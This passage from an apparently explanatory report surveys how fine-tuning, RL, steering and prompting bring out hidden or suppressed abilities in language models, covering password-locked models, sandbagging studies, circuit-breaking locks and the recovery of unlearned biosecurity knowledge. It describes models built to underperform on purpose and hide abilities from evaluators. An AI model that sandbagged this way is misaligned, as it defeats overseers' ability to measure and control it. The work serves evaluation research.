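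Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, tried to give models practice with much less opportunity to learn anything new. They first used RL on a single problem with its answer. Then they let the model attempt the test problems repeatedly and rewarded whichever answer it gave most often, without using the answer key. This mainly makes a model more consistent, since an answer it rarely gives gets no reward. Before this practice, models that developers had fine-tuned for mathematics led their base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by an average of 27 points. After the base and fine-tuned models had all practiced, the gap almost disappeared. Scores were nearly the same on problems kept out of the practice, and Llama models showed a similar pattern.

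The exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a much stronger model's solutions and kept its lead after the practice. That suggests its training had taught it something the base model could not do, which fits Li and Liu's point about SFT on a stronger model's solutions. The choice of examples can matter a lot even in small runs. When Wang and Heckel fine-tuned a smaller Qwen model on 1,000 examples from each of four collections, its accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points.

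Fine-tuning can change how models rank, but it doesn't always. *No Second Run* (2026) fine-tuned 13 saved versions of one model from different points in its original training. The version that ranked first beforehand fell to third, and the version that ranked sixth rose to first. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026), however, four base models kept the same order on a software engineering test after the same fine-tuning on 70,000 examples. Four models are too few to show that rankings are generally stable, and the paper treats the result only as a consistency check.

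Some honest models improved after Taylor and colleagues trained them on just one successful transcript from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4. One model gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and another, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, gained 10 points on a group of reasoning tasks. Luck may have contributed to these gains, because the team reported whichever stage of training gave the largest improvement on the test itself.

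The content of the example probably mattered little, at least for the Llama model, because training it on a programming transcript raised its score on the reasoning tasks by the same 10 points. A programming solution is unlikely to contain the answers to those tasks, so the example may have changed how the model worked through problems in general. This could be elicitation, but the result doesn't rule out that the model learned a better way to reason.

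### Whether a small run can teach many facts

Evaluators can reply that SFT on a few hundred questions cannot teach a model many facts, so any large gain must come from knowledge it already had. Research on how models learn facts gives this reply some support. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) first asked PaLM 2-S, a Google model from 2023, simple questions such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. They collected 170 answers to each question under varied prompts, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never got it right. About 36% of the facts were unknown.

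The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on questions outside the training data peaked after 5 to 10 passes through that data, when it had learned most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. An evaluator who stops training at the peak will therefore teach the model few new facts. After 50 passes, the model had learned all the unknown facts in the training data, but this hardly helped it with other unknown facts. The fine-tuned models correctly answered at most 3.2% of test questions about unknown facts, whatever mix of facts they were trained on. If such questions make up 36% of a test, that adds only about one percentage point to the total score.

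Learning the new facts also made the model give more wrong answers about facts it already knew. When Gekhman and colleagues trained the model only on unknown facts, its overall test accuracy fell from 37.5% at the best stopping point to 25.8% after 50 passes. Its accuracy on questions it had originally answered correctly under every prompt fell from 96% to 56%. In runs like this, fine-tuned accuracy is more likely to understate what the original model knew than to overstate it.

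*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, shows that a fairly modest run can nevertheless teach thousands of facts. The researchers trained small open models on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. In their main experiment, the model learned about 95% of the unknown facts, but its accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell by about 15 points, apparently because new facts interfered with similar old ones. For example, after learning that an invented city called Bergadena was in Greece, a model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan.

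Kaplan and colleagues reduced this loss to about 2 points by penalising the model for moving away from its earlier answers, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a fine-tuned model learned nothing new just because its old knowledge is intact.

The gain in test score depends on how many of the newly learned facts the test covers. Suppose a field contains 10,000 separate facts and the evaluator trains the model on 500 of them, chosen at random. Even if the model learns them all, it will be able to answer only about 5% of the test questions it couldn't answer before. Model B in the earlier table knew 30% of the tested facts and learned another 18%, which is about a quarter of those it lacked. If the facts are unrelated, the training set would have to cover about a quarter of the field to produce that gain. That is implausible for virology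 as a whole but plausible for a public test whose questions repeatedly draw on the same 2,000 facts, because training on 500 of them would be enough.

The reply is weakest when the training material is documents. Five hundred short questions might contain 50,000 tokens. In *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026), researchers used up to 700 million tokens of computer-generated documents and questions, about 14,000 times as much, to teach a model with 8 billion parameters the contents of a set of texts. Its accuracy kept rising as they added data, and it eventually did slightly better than a system that looked up relevant passages before answering. But *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025) reports that simply training on facts, paraphrases or documents tends to work poorly, and that large gains depend on varied material mixed with some data like that used in the model's original training.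 Fine-tuning on virology papers may therefore teach a model less than the number of pages suggests, though a well-designed run of the same size could teach it a great deal.

The reply also fails when a few examples reveal a rule. Generic names of antiviral drugs commonly end in "-vir", and a model that learns this from thirty examples can classify hundreds of drugs it has never seen. A model can likewise learn patterns in multiple-choice options from a few examples and apply them to new questions. The number of facts in the training set therefore doesn't limit how many test answers the model can gain. Excess description length (EDL) addresses this more directly by measuring how much generalizable information a model took from its training data.

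For short runs on unrelated facts, though, a large gain probably comes mostly from knowledge the model already had. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites recent work that found the main obstacle to factual accuracy is recalling facts, rather than storing them. An evaluator may also be able to limit how much fine-tuning teaches the model by choosing which weights to train. When Kaplan and colleagues updated only the attention layers, which pass information between words, the model learned 1% of the unknown facts but still answered 95% of the known training questions correctly. Its accuracy on known facts outside the training set was 93%, compared with 78% after ordinary fine-tuning. They tested this on small models and simple facts, and the method might not stop a model from learning patterns in the test or a new skill.

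## How fine-tuning can miss knowledge and skill the model has

Even when a fine-tuning run teaches a model nothing, the score can be too low because the run may not bring out everything the model knows. In the earlier formula, this happens when e, the share of known facts that the run brings out, is below 1. Evaluators can't normally measure e because they would need to know in advance what the original model could do. Researchers have avoided this problem by deliberately hiding abilities in models and then testing whether fine-tuning recovers them.

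### Models with a known ceiling

A password-locked model performs well only when the prompt contains a password, and otherwise seems much weaker. *Password-locked models*, an early post on the idea, argues that a deceptive model might be able to underperform in similar circumstances. So if a safety plan depends on a model being too weak for some task, the tests used to show this should be able to bring out a locked ability.

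Greenblatt and colleagues built such models for five tasks: writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code, answering MMLU questions, and a toy task of applying simple functions one after another. For all but the toy task, they started from pretrained models with about 7 billion parameters. In training examples where the prompt contained the password, the answer was a good one, such as the output of the same base model after extra training on the task. In the other examples, the answer came from a much weaker model, usually one with about a billion parameters.

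The password was a sentence saying that the problem was special and needed careful reading. Most of the examples without it contained some other irrelevant sentence, so that the model would learn to respond to the password rather than to any out-of-place sentence.

The password gives no help with the task, so it counts as a reasonable prompt, and the score with the password shows what the model can do. That score is used as the ceiling. The researchers then fine-tune the locked model without the password, on problems they didn't use to lock it, and measure how much of the gap between its scores with and without the password they recover. If a model scores 25% without the password, 60% with it and 53% after fine-tuning, fine-tuning has recovered 80% of the gap. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) treats the password score as the true ceiling because the password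 restores the original model's performance almost perfectly.

Fine-tuning can still exceed the ceiling. In the sandbagging study by Taylor and colleagues, which used locked versions of Llama-3.3-70B, one model always did better after training on a single demonstration than it did with its password. Training raised another's score on a set of cybersecurity challenges by about 35 points, although its password added only 13. The training must have done more than undo the lock. Recovering 100% of the gap therefore doesn't prove that a run brought out all the ability the lock had hidden, because new ability could make up for what the run missed, as with Model C in the earlier table.

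### How many demonstrations, and how good

On tasks with long answers, Greenblatt and colleagues often recovered most of the hidden performance with one good demonstration, and 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. On MMLU, they needed a few hundred. They suggest this is because an MMLU answer is a single letter, which carries less information than a complete solution and is easier to memorize. Tests of biological knowledge such as WMDP-Bio are also multiple choice, so a few dozen training questions may be too few to bring out what a model knows. Taylor and colleagues did recover multiple-choice performance with a single demonstration, but that demonstration included written reasoning as well as the answer.

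Training on more demonstrations doesn't make up for bad ones. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, the locked models outperformed Llama-7B but stayed below their ceilings, however many answers they trained on. They probably outperformed Llama-7B because they couldn't copy all of its errors. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had evaluated Claude 3's abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Such training might hide any abilities Claude 3 had beyond those of the earlier model.

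Even correct demonstrations can limit a fine-tuned model's performance. When the task was to explain mistakes in code, the researchers fine-tuned the locked model on reference explanations, and its score stayed well below the ceiling. They had developed the hidden ability with RL, which produced better explanations than training on the references could. When they fine-tuned the locked model on explanations from the RL-trained model instead, its score came very close to the ceiling. A real evaluator can't do this, because such demonstrations would be examples of the ability the evaluator is trying to find.

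The amount of detail in the demonstrations can also affect the score. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained small models to judge whether a user's request was safe. Adding a one-sentence reason after each verdict in the training examples raised accuracy by 4 points, while adding a meaningless sentence of the same length did not help. Because the reason came after the verdict, the model could not use it to reach a decision, so it can only have helped by improving the training. Some of the gain may have come from teaching the model something new, since the reasons contained information that the verdicts lacked. Still, an evaluator who trains only on correct answers may get a lower score than one who adds explanations.

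Evaluators sometimes have demonstrations for only part of what they want to test. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on demonstrations from one area of mathematics completely unlocked the others, and that training on one group of MMLU subjects usually unlocked the rest, though results varied by subject. This was true even when they had locked each subject with a different password.

Taylor and colleagues had mixed results with the same approach. They had trained one model to underperform on many tasks, and training it on a demonstration of almost any of these tasks also improved its performance on the others. The model with the hidden cybersecurity skill underperformed only on the test of that skill. Training it on other tasks recovered almost none of the skill, and the team looking for sandbagging wrongly classified it as honest.

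Training material that is further from the test can teach the model less about the answers, but it is more likely to miss an ability the model hides only on a narrow range of tasks. Redwood Research describes a similar problem with small sets of tasks. If an evaluator has ten dangerous tasks and trains on five of them, a model that holds back on only one of the ten has an even chance of never being trained on that task.

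### When there are rewards but no demonstrations

Without good demonstrations, evaluators can still use RL. In their simplest RL method, Greenblatt and colleagues had the locked model answer 640 problems, trained it on the best 64 answers, and repeated this 50 times. This and a related method recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and in explaining mistakes, as long as the locked model already answered correctly often enough.

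In mathematics, the locked model imitated a model that could solve almost none of the problems, so RL had few correct answers to reinforce and worked much less well. RL couldn't unlock a model trained to produce random text unless given the password.

Progress in RL depends heavily on how often the model already succeeds. A model that answers correctly once in 10 attempts will produce about 64 correct answers in a round of 640, enough to fill the next training set. A model that is right once in 10,000 attempts has only about a 6% chance of producing even one. Greenblatt and colleagues found that a little supervised training on mediocre demonstrations before RL often led to high scores sooner. So an evaluator who goes straight to RL and sees no progress can't conclude that the model lacks the ability.

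### Harder locks

The locks may be unusually easy to undo because the researchers created most of them by fine-tuning, which often changes a model only superficially. Greenblatt and colleagues checked this on the toy task by training a very small model from scratch to be locked. Unlocking it took two to four times as many demonstrations as unlocking a model they had locked after its original training, although the total was still small.

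In another, less reassuring check, the researchers fine-tuned locked models on answers from the weak model. This should have reinforced the lock, but scores rose slightly on two of the four main tasks. The gains were much smaller than with good demonstrations, but they suggest that almost any further training can loosen some locks. In *brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, Basani, Tan and Li raise a similar concern about tests for deception. Fine-tuning may accidentally erase the behaviour that researchers planted, so a method can appear to succeed only because the test model was fragile.

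Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, tried to build a stronger lock with a method called circuit-breaking. Ordinary locking trains a model's answers to be worse without the password. Circuit-breaking also changes the model's internal activity when the password is missing, which should make the ability harder to recover. They tested both kinds of lock on WMDP's multiple-choice questions and on programming problems:

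| Test and lock | Prompting | Steering | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP questions, ordinary lock | Worked | Failed | Worked |
| WMDP questions, circuit-breaking | Worked | Failed | Worked |
| Programming, circuit-breaking | Failed | Failed | Worked |

Prompting here includes giving the model solved examples and writing the beginning of its answer for it. Steering means adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity while it runs. Combining methods generally helped. Training the models not to refuse requests also recovered hidden ability on programming, but it lowered most scores in the study by Taylor and colleagues. They suggest that this training often worked in earlier studies because the training requests were much closer to the test. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning whenever evaluators have enough access to do it.

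Le and colleagues later confirmed that fine-tuning works well on ordinary locks. They locked eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including two from the Qwen3 family, and tested them on school science questions. Fine-tuning recovered an average of 90% to 103% of the gap, depending on the model. They also got steering to work on multiple-choice questions by setting the internal activity to the level it had when the model answered honestly, rather than adding a fixed amount to it. This worked about as well as fine-tuning and also recovered almost all the hidden performance on WMDP's biology questions.

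Circuit-breaking gave a very different result. When Le and colleagues applied it to a small Qwen model, fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the gap, even though the model still had the ability and scored within four points of the original when given the password. Hofstätter and colleagues had successfully fine-tuned circuit-broken models, but they used different models and training data, so it isn't clear whether a better run would have worked on the Qwen model. An evaluator testing an ordinary model would have no password to show what the model can do, so a failed run would look the same as a missing ability.

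Abilities that go unnoticed by accident may also be harder to bring out than those locked behind a password. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models to perform well with the password, so the good behaviour was prominent in the model even when it didn't show. They expect fine-tuning to need more examples when the right behaviour is less prominent, so they think their results are weaker evidence about ordinary underperformance than about deliberate hiding. Researchers also can't build a test model around an ability they don't know how to bring out, so, according to Redwood Research, such experiments can only test whether a method recovers performance that researchers have already seen.

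### Training settings

Even with the right data, the result of fine-tuning depends on training choices such as the number of epochs, which are complete passes through the training examples. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained on a single demonstration, they compared 256, 512 and 1,024 passes and kept the number that worked best. With several hundred demonstrations, they compared one, two and four passes. Someone who made only four passes over a single demonstration might have concluded that one example was not enough.

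More passes aren't always better, though. In experiments by Gekhman and colleagues, long training made the model worse at recalling facts it already knew. The best number of passes depends on the task, so the evaluator has to try several.

The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the weights. If it is too low, the model hardly changes before training ends, and if it is too high, the changes can damage what the model already does well. Greenblatt and colleagues used a tenth of the rate for MMLU that they used for tasks with long answers.

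The best learning rate also depends on which weights the evaluator trains. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of the model's weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheaper method, leaves them unchanged and trains a small set of added weights. According to Thinking Machines' *lora primer*, a guide from an AI company that offers fine-tuning, LoRA typically needs a learning rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning does, and people often keep the old rate by mistake when they switch to LoRA.

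In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) looked at 64 papers on variants of LoRA and found that 46 reported results at only one learning rate. They tuned the rate separately for ten methods, including the original LoRA, on models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters. The methods' best scores were within 1% to 2% of each other, though some methods needed a rate ten times higher than others. Many of the reported advantages may therefore have come from a rate that happened to suit one method better. An evaluator who uses a single standard rate could likewise underestimate a model.

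Alderete and colleagues found a similar effect when they compared LoRA with full fine-tuning. At conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning did better by 2 to 3 points. For one of their two models, they chose both learning rates with the same search, and the difference disappeared. But a good learning rate doesn't remove every limitation of LoRA. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA does worse when applied only to the attention layers, even if the number of trained weights stays the same. Kaplan and colleagues had found that training only these layers taught a model few new facts, so this restriction may teach the model less but also bring out less of what it can already do.

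Two runs with identical data and settings can also score differently by chance, because the random seed affects the order of the examples and the starting values of any new weights. Alderete and colleagues cite earlier work in which the scores of BERT-Large, a language model from 2018, had a standard deviation of 6 to 10 points on tasks with little training data when only the seed changed. If scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 6 points, about one run in six will score more than 6 points below the average. Recent models may vary less, but Le and colleagues found a standard deviation of 10 percentage points in the share of the gap they recovered from one of their eleven models.

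An evaluator can reduce these errors by trying several settings and seeds and using separate questions to choose among them. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates what training can achieve by taking a score near the top of the range for many trained models built with a given amount of computing. No such collection exists for a new model that only its developer has trained, and the score from a single run could fall anywhere in the range.

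### The chess experiment

The format of the training data can also have a lasting effect. The 2024 chess experiment that Lawrence Chan commented on used GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time. The researcher gave it positions from several thousand games and asked for the next move, mainly counting how often the move was illegal. One group of prompts contained the whole game so far as a single block of standard chess notation. The other presented the moves one at a time, as if the user and the model were playing by message.

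Before fine-tuning, the results depended heavily on the prompt. Among prompts that almost always led to an answer in the form of a chess move, the rate of illegal moves ranged from about 5% to just over 25%. Telling the model it was playing Black had a large effect, while saying it was playing White had hardly any.

The researcher then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on good moves for each prompt, which largely removed the differences due to wording. The five copies that saw the whole game also tended to choose the same moves, which suggests they had learned to play in much the same way. But the copies that saw one move at a time still made clearly more illegal moves. They also agreed with the fine-tuned whole-game copies less often than the original model did when it was shown the whole game.

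None of the fine-tuned copies did as well as GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related model that continues a text instead of replying to messages. Without fine-tuning, it made illegal moves only about 0.1% of the time as White and 0.25% as Black. The researcher suspected that either the chat format or the training that turns a model into a chatbot made the others play worse. The comparison doesn't prove that GPT-3.5 Turbo had the same hidden ability, though, because the two models had different weights and the Instruct model may simply have been better at chess.

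A strong chess program rated the chat model's legal moves, with the best prompts, about as good as the other model's, and the gap between formats was harder to see. But this measure was noisier, and it left out positions where any of the compared models had made an illegal move, which were probably the hardest ones.

The post originally concluded that fine-tuned performance is very weak evidence of what many people could achieve by trying different formats. Fabien Roger, one of the researchers behind the password-locked models, replied that this conclusion was too strong. He said the training might have been too short, and GPT-3.5 might be a special case because it had probably seen a huge number of games in standard notation. He would have been surprised if closing the gap took a huge amount of data. He also asked how many examples the researcher had used, whether better examples would help,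 and whether the researcher had tried other learning rates, numbers of epochs and seeds. OpenAI's fine-tuning service might also have been training only a very small LoRA add-on.

Roger's objections caution against concluding that fine-tuning fails in general, or that the move-by-move format can never work. But they also support the view that the score from one run does not establish the most a model can do. An evaluator who had tried only the move-by-move format would have reported a score that someone else could beat with the same model and games by arranging the moves differently. If more data or a better learning rate would have fixed the problem, the first score was still too low.

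In October 2024, the same researcher published a follow-up with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The task was to classify 256 tweets as positive or negative, which the model could already do when asked. This time the prompt only told it to "evaluate" the text, so it had to learn what that meant from the training examples. The researcher tried four pairs of labels: 1 for positive and 0 for negative, the same numbers reversed, the words "Positive" and "Negative", and the arbitrary words "Horizontal" and "Vertical".

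The fine-tuned models could also classify tweets in French, whichever of the four label pairs they were trained with. The researcher then asked them to give the opposite of their usual evaluation. Only models trained with one of the two natural pairs ever learned to do this, although all the models had done well on ordinary new tweets. The choice of labels affected how far the training carried over to a different version of the task.

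The experiment used only a simple task and very uniform examples. The researcher had hoped to use the idea to show that past capability evaluations had missed something, but reported being unable to. The experiment mainly gives evaluators a reason to test a fine-tuned model in more than one format, especially if they trained it in only one.

### Routes a run leaves untried

Every fine-tuning run also trains the model to approach the task in a particular way. If the training examples are multiple-choice virology questions followed only by the letter of the answer, the model learns to answer immediately. Many current models do better when they write out their reasoning first, and this kind of training can make them worse at doing so.

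*Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) reports that small reasoning models can stop writing out their reasoning altogether when fine-tuned on chemistry questions whose answers include no reasoning. In *Why2Speak* (2026), researchers trained a model to decide when to intervene in a situation, using examples that gave only the correct decision. The model got better at deciding immediately, but its reasoning got worse. The paper reports a score of 0.367 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.536 for the model before this training. Prompting the model to reason again didn't reverse the decline.

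*GRADE* (2026) reports an even larger drop with a model trained to assess the replies of AI tutors. After LoRA fine-tuning, one of its scores was 0.72 when it answered directly and 0.22 with its reasoning mode switched on. In that mode, the model left its reasoning empty and then solved the mathematics problems instead of assessing the replies. Before fine-tuning, switching on the reasoning mode had made almost no difference. Training on an expanded set of examples brought the score back to 0.72.

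An evaluator who tests such a model only in the mode it was trained in won't notice the loss. The fine-tuned model may score higher than the original model does when answering immediately, but lower than the original model would with time to reason. Evaluators can check for this by comparing the fine-tuned score with the best score from prompting the original model, with reasoning allowed.

Using more computing time on each question can also raise a score. Suppose a model reasons its way to the right option 60% of the time and to the same wrong option 40% of the time. If it tries the question 25 times independently and gives its most common answer, it will be right about 85% of the time. The weights are the same in both cases, so an evaluator who allows only one attempt will underestimate what the model can do. The method works only if the model favours the right answer, and more attempts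 make it less accurate if it favours the wrong one.

Fine-tuning also doesn't help to estimate what a model could gain from tools, or from software that lets it work through a task in many steps, as Greenblatt and colleagues note. On factual questions, a search engine might supply the answer itself. That gain wouldn't count as latent capability, but it does count towards trainable capability, C(B), because a misuser could use the same search engine. OpenAI's gpt-oss study combined fine-tuning with tool use and extra attempts for this reason.

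A model's best way of doing a task may also be one that no person would demonstrate. AI agents on RE-Bench check their scores more often than people do and explore very large numbers of alternative lines of reasoning. Redwood Research argues that models that are weaker than people overall may still have particular advantages, such as remembering much more of what is on the internet. A virologist asked to troubleshoot an experiment might write down the two most likely causes. A model might do better by listing thirty and ruling them out one by one, but training it to copy the virologist would discourage this.

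Training on human solutions can fail to improve a model even when their strategy is good. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that people often write solutions that are shorter than a model's or in a different style. A model trained on them may copy these surface features without getting better at finding correct answers. This is a particular risk for small models, and the paper describes one with 2 billion parameters that struggled to learn from solutions in a prescribed format.

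People can partly make up for this by putting more effort into the demonstrations. Redwood Research gives the example of a person spending a week on something an AI agent does in five minutes. RL can also help, because it rewards success without prescribing the method. But when there are very many strategies, the model may never try the best one during training. A capable model might also deliberately interfere with its own training, though all the failures described here can happen without that.

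Some abilities may be out of reach for both methods. Redwood Research describes a hypothetical model that keeps learning as it works and can improve at a task over a month. It might have gained this ability by generalizing from much shorter tasks, without being trained directly on month-long ones. Developers might have no practical way to fine-tune it on tasks that long, and a short test wouldn't measure what it could do by the end of the month.

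## Testing recall of facts left out of the training data

An evaluator can separate teaching from elicitation by choosing questions so that nothing in the training set reveals an answer in the test set. In this held-out-facts test, the evaluator collects facts that nobody could infer from one another, splits them at random into a training set T and a test set V, fine-tunes the model on T, and measures its accuracy on V.

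Birthdays suit the test because knowing one stranger's birth year doesn't help anyone work out another's. If training on the birthdays in T makes a model much more accurate on those in V, the training can't have taught it the dates in V. Either the model had already stored them, or it learned a way of answering the test, such as always replying with a letter or avoiding the earliest and latest years on offer.

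Deeb and Roger developed the test to find out whether unlearning removes information from a model or only makes it harder to reach. They define removal strictly. Suppose a question has two plausible answers, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the true answer and U(θ) the model's weights after unlearning. The information is gone only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

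where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the true answer had been 1949, the weights after unlearning would not be predictably different. Nobody can rerun history to check this, so Deeb and Roger use accuracy on V as a substitute. High accuracy shows that the information is still there, while accuracy near chance suggests, but doesn't prove, that it is gone.

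### What unlearning leaves behind

Deeb and Roger worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and used four sets of questions:

| Questions | Where the model learned the facts | How the researchers limited overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Years of 20th-century events | Original training | Chose separate events |
| MMLU | Original training | Grouped subjects into ten broad categories and kept each category whole |
| WMDP, biology and cybersecurity | Original training | Removed skill-based questions and near-duplicates |
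| Birthdays of invented people | Fine-tuning by the researchers | Generated names and years at random |

For each set, T had 628 questions and V had 157. The researchers tried three unlearning methods. Gradient difference reverses ordinary training on the facts to be forgotten while training normally on other material. RMU disturbs the model's internal activity on hazardous text but not on other text. The third method trains the model on wrong answers. For the main results, the researchers limited the strength of each method so that the model lost at most 5% of its accuracy on material it was supposed to keep.

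They then trained each unlearned model on T and calculated a recovery rate by dividing the model's accuracy on V by the original model's accuracy after the same training. For facts from the original training, the rate was at least 88% for every unlearning method.

Giving both models the same practice removes much of the effect of test habits, but guessing still inflates the recovery rate. If the original model scored 70%, for example, a model that had lost every fact would still show a recovery rate of 36%, because guessing gives a score of 25%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean that the unlearned model scored about 62%. Subtracting 25 points from both scores lowers that rate to 81%, which is too small a change to alter the conclusion that most of the information had survived.

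On the questions about years, training on T restored high accuracy on the facts RMU was meant to erase, even when Deeb and Roger made the unlearning so strong that accuracy on the material to be kept fell to 25%.

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, recovered unlearned knowledge without training on any related questions. They applied two unlearning methods, RMU and LLMU, to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell from 71% to 11% with RMU and 3% with LLMU. The LLMU model gave valid answers to only about one question in twenty, but 59% of those answers were correct. Rewording the questions, translating them or adding solved examples raised accuracy to at most 21% for RMU and 37% for LLMU.

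Doshi and Stickland then fine-tuned both models on OpenWebText, a general collection of web pages, and accuracy rose to 72% and 73%. They trained for 1,000 steps, but found that 100 were enough in most cases. The models could hardly have learned enough specialised biology from so little general web text to gain 60 to 70 points, and the text doesn't give them practice with multiple-choice questions. But training on unrelated text may not undo narrower suppression. In the sandbagging study by Taylor and colleagues, training on other tasks recovered almost none of a hidden cybersecurity skill.

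### Facts added by fine-tuning

Deeb and Roger got a different result with the invented birthdays, which the model had learned only through the researchers' fine-tuning. The recovery rate was still high after RMU, but below 35% after gradient difference and after training on wrong answers. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, a 35% recovery rate would mean a score not far above guessing.

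Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model superficially, so its changes are easy to reverse. Researchers who plant facts by fine-tuning and then remove them may therefore overestimate how well their removal method would work on facts from the original training. This evidence comes from only one set of questions.

The low recovery rate could also mean that training on T failed to bring out birthdays that were still in the model. A second experiment makes this less likely. Deeb and Roger taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. They then trained only the second half to withhold some people's birthdays and still give others'. The first half didn't change, so it still held the information. Accuracy was 35% on the suppressed birthdays and 82% on the others. Training on T quickly raised accuracy on the suppressed birthdays to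 83%, even though the model had learned to withhold facts about particular people rather than a whole subject.

### Subtracting test habits with an untaught model

An evaluator can measure test habits by giving the same training to a comparable model that never saw the facts. This untaught model has nothing relevant to recall, so any improvement on V must come from learning how to take the test. The evaluator subtracts its gain from that of the model under evaluation. Suppose the results are:

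| | Before training on T | After training on T | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model under evaluation | 40% | 62% | 22 points |
| Untaught model | 26% | 33% | 7 points |

The difference in gains is 15 points, which is evidence of stored knowledge that the training brought out. To convert the scores into a share of facts, let s be the share that the evaluated model can recall. It gets those right, and on the rest it does as well as the untaught model. After training, therefore,

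s + (1 − s) × 0.33 = 0.62

which gives s = 0.43. The same calculation with the earlier scores gives 0.19. The training has raised the share of facts the model can recall from about 19% to 43%, a larger change than the 15 points suggest, because the model would have got some of the newly recalled answers right anyway. The 43% is a lower bound on what the model had stored, since the training may have missed some facts.

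The subtraction is precise only when the test has many questions. If we treat the four scores as independent, the 15-point difference has a standard error of about 7.5 points with 157 questions in V. With 868 questions, the standard error would be just over 3 points.

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models suit this comparison because they have the same design, size (6.9 billion parameters) and amount of training (550 billion tokens). The researchers wondered whether the filtered models did badly on WMDP-Bio only because the filter had also removed practice with multiple-choice questions. To check, they trained the unfiltered model and one filtered model on 98,764 multiple-choice examples, after removing any that might teach the relevant biology.

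On the 868 harder questions, the unfiltered model's score rose by 2.07 points, from 43.6% to 45.6%, and the filtered model's rose by 1.96 points, from 33.9% to 35.8%. The two gains differ by about a tenth of a point. Without the filtered model for comparison, an evaluator might have attributed the two-point rise to hidden biological knowledge.

Two other experiments with the filtered models show how test-taking habits can make results misleading. In the first, O'Brien and colleagues altered the models' internal activity in a way they had optimised on 32 separate questions. This worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions but failed when the software scored each possible answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. They suspect that the models had learned tricks for choosing among options.

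In the second, they trained models on biology papers that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had rewritten to contain false information. This often raised the filtered models' scores. False papers shouldn't teach correct facts, so the researchers suspect that exposure to biological vocabulary alone helped the models exploit patterns in the questions.

A filtered model is an imperfect control because it may have learned some of the facts from text the filter missed. Subtracting its gain would then remove some real recall and make the estimate too low. Cost is a bigger obstacle. The computing contract for the project's original training runs was worth $476,000, and training a matching version of a leading commercial model without the facts would cost far more.

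A cheaper option is to keep the model and invent the facts. The original Llama model had never seen Deeb and Roger's invented birthdays. After they gave it the same training on T, its accuracy on V was at most 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. They reported the best result they could get, so luck may explain part of the difference. But invented birthdays can't show how much a model would gain from patterns in the WMDP answer options. To measure that, an evaluator would need invented questions that resemble the real ones.

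### How much training real ignorance takes to undo

The filtered models also show how much training a model may need if it lacks the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on 24,453 scientific papers about the filtered subjects, including papers that had been used to write WMDP's test questions. Two passes through the collection took 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training substantially, and withstood more than ten times as much training as the suppression methods they were compared with.

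Deeb and Roger's 628 questions, seen six times, might amount to 400,000 tokens, or just over a thousandth as much. Models can learn more efficiently from questions than from papers, and the models differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But the gap makes it even harder to argue that Deeb and Roger's unlearned models had learned the facts from scratch.

The suppression methods in this comparison were stronger than those that Deeb and Roger tested. They included circuit-breaking alone and circuit-breaking combined with latent adversarial training, in which researchers disturb the model's internal activity to provoke the unwanted answers and train the model to resist. The fine-tuning on Wikipedia quickly overcame both. Circuit-breaking had held up much better in Le and colleagues' small Qwen model, so its strength seems to depend on the model and the training run.

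Filtering may work better because the model never acquires the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues describe a related 2025 proof of concept by Lee and others (not the group that studied learning rates). Lee and others trained new models to imitate an existing one on filtered text and reached similar conclusions. The new models had at most 500 million parameters, and the fine-tuning tests lasted at most 500 steps.

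Someone may still be able to recover the knowledge from a model that resists 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. Those steps took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good training data is the more important obstacle, since WMDP and its associated data cost over $200,000 to make. None of their defences withstood fine-tuning combined with a relevant passage in the prompt. So a filtered model may have low latent capability but high trainable capability for someone with the right documents.

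### Looking for knowledge inside the model

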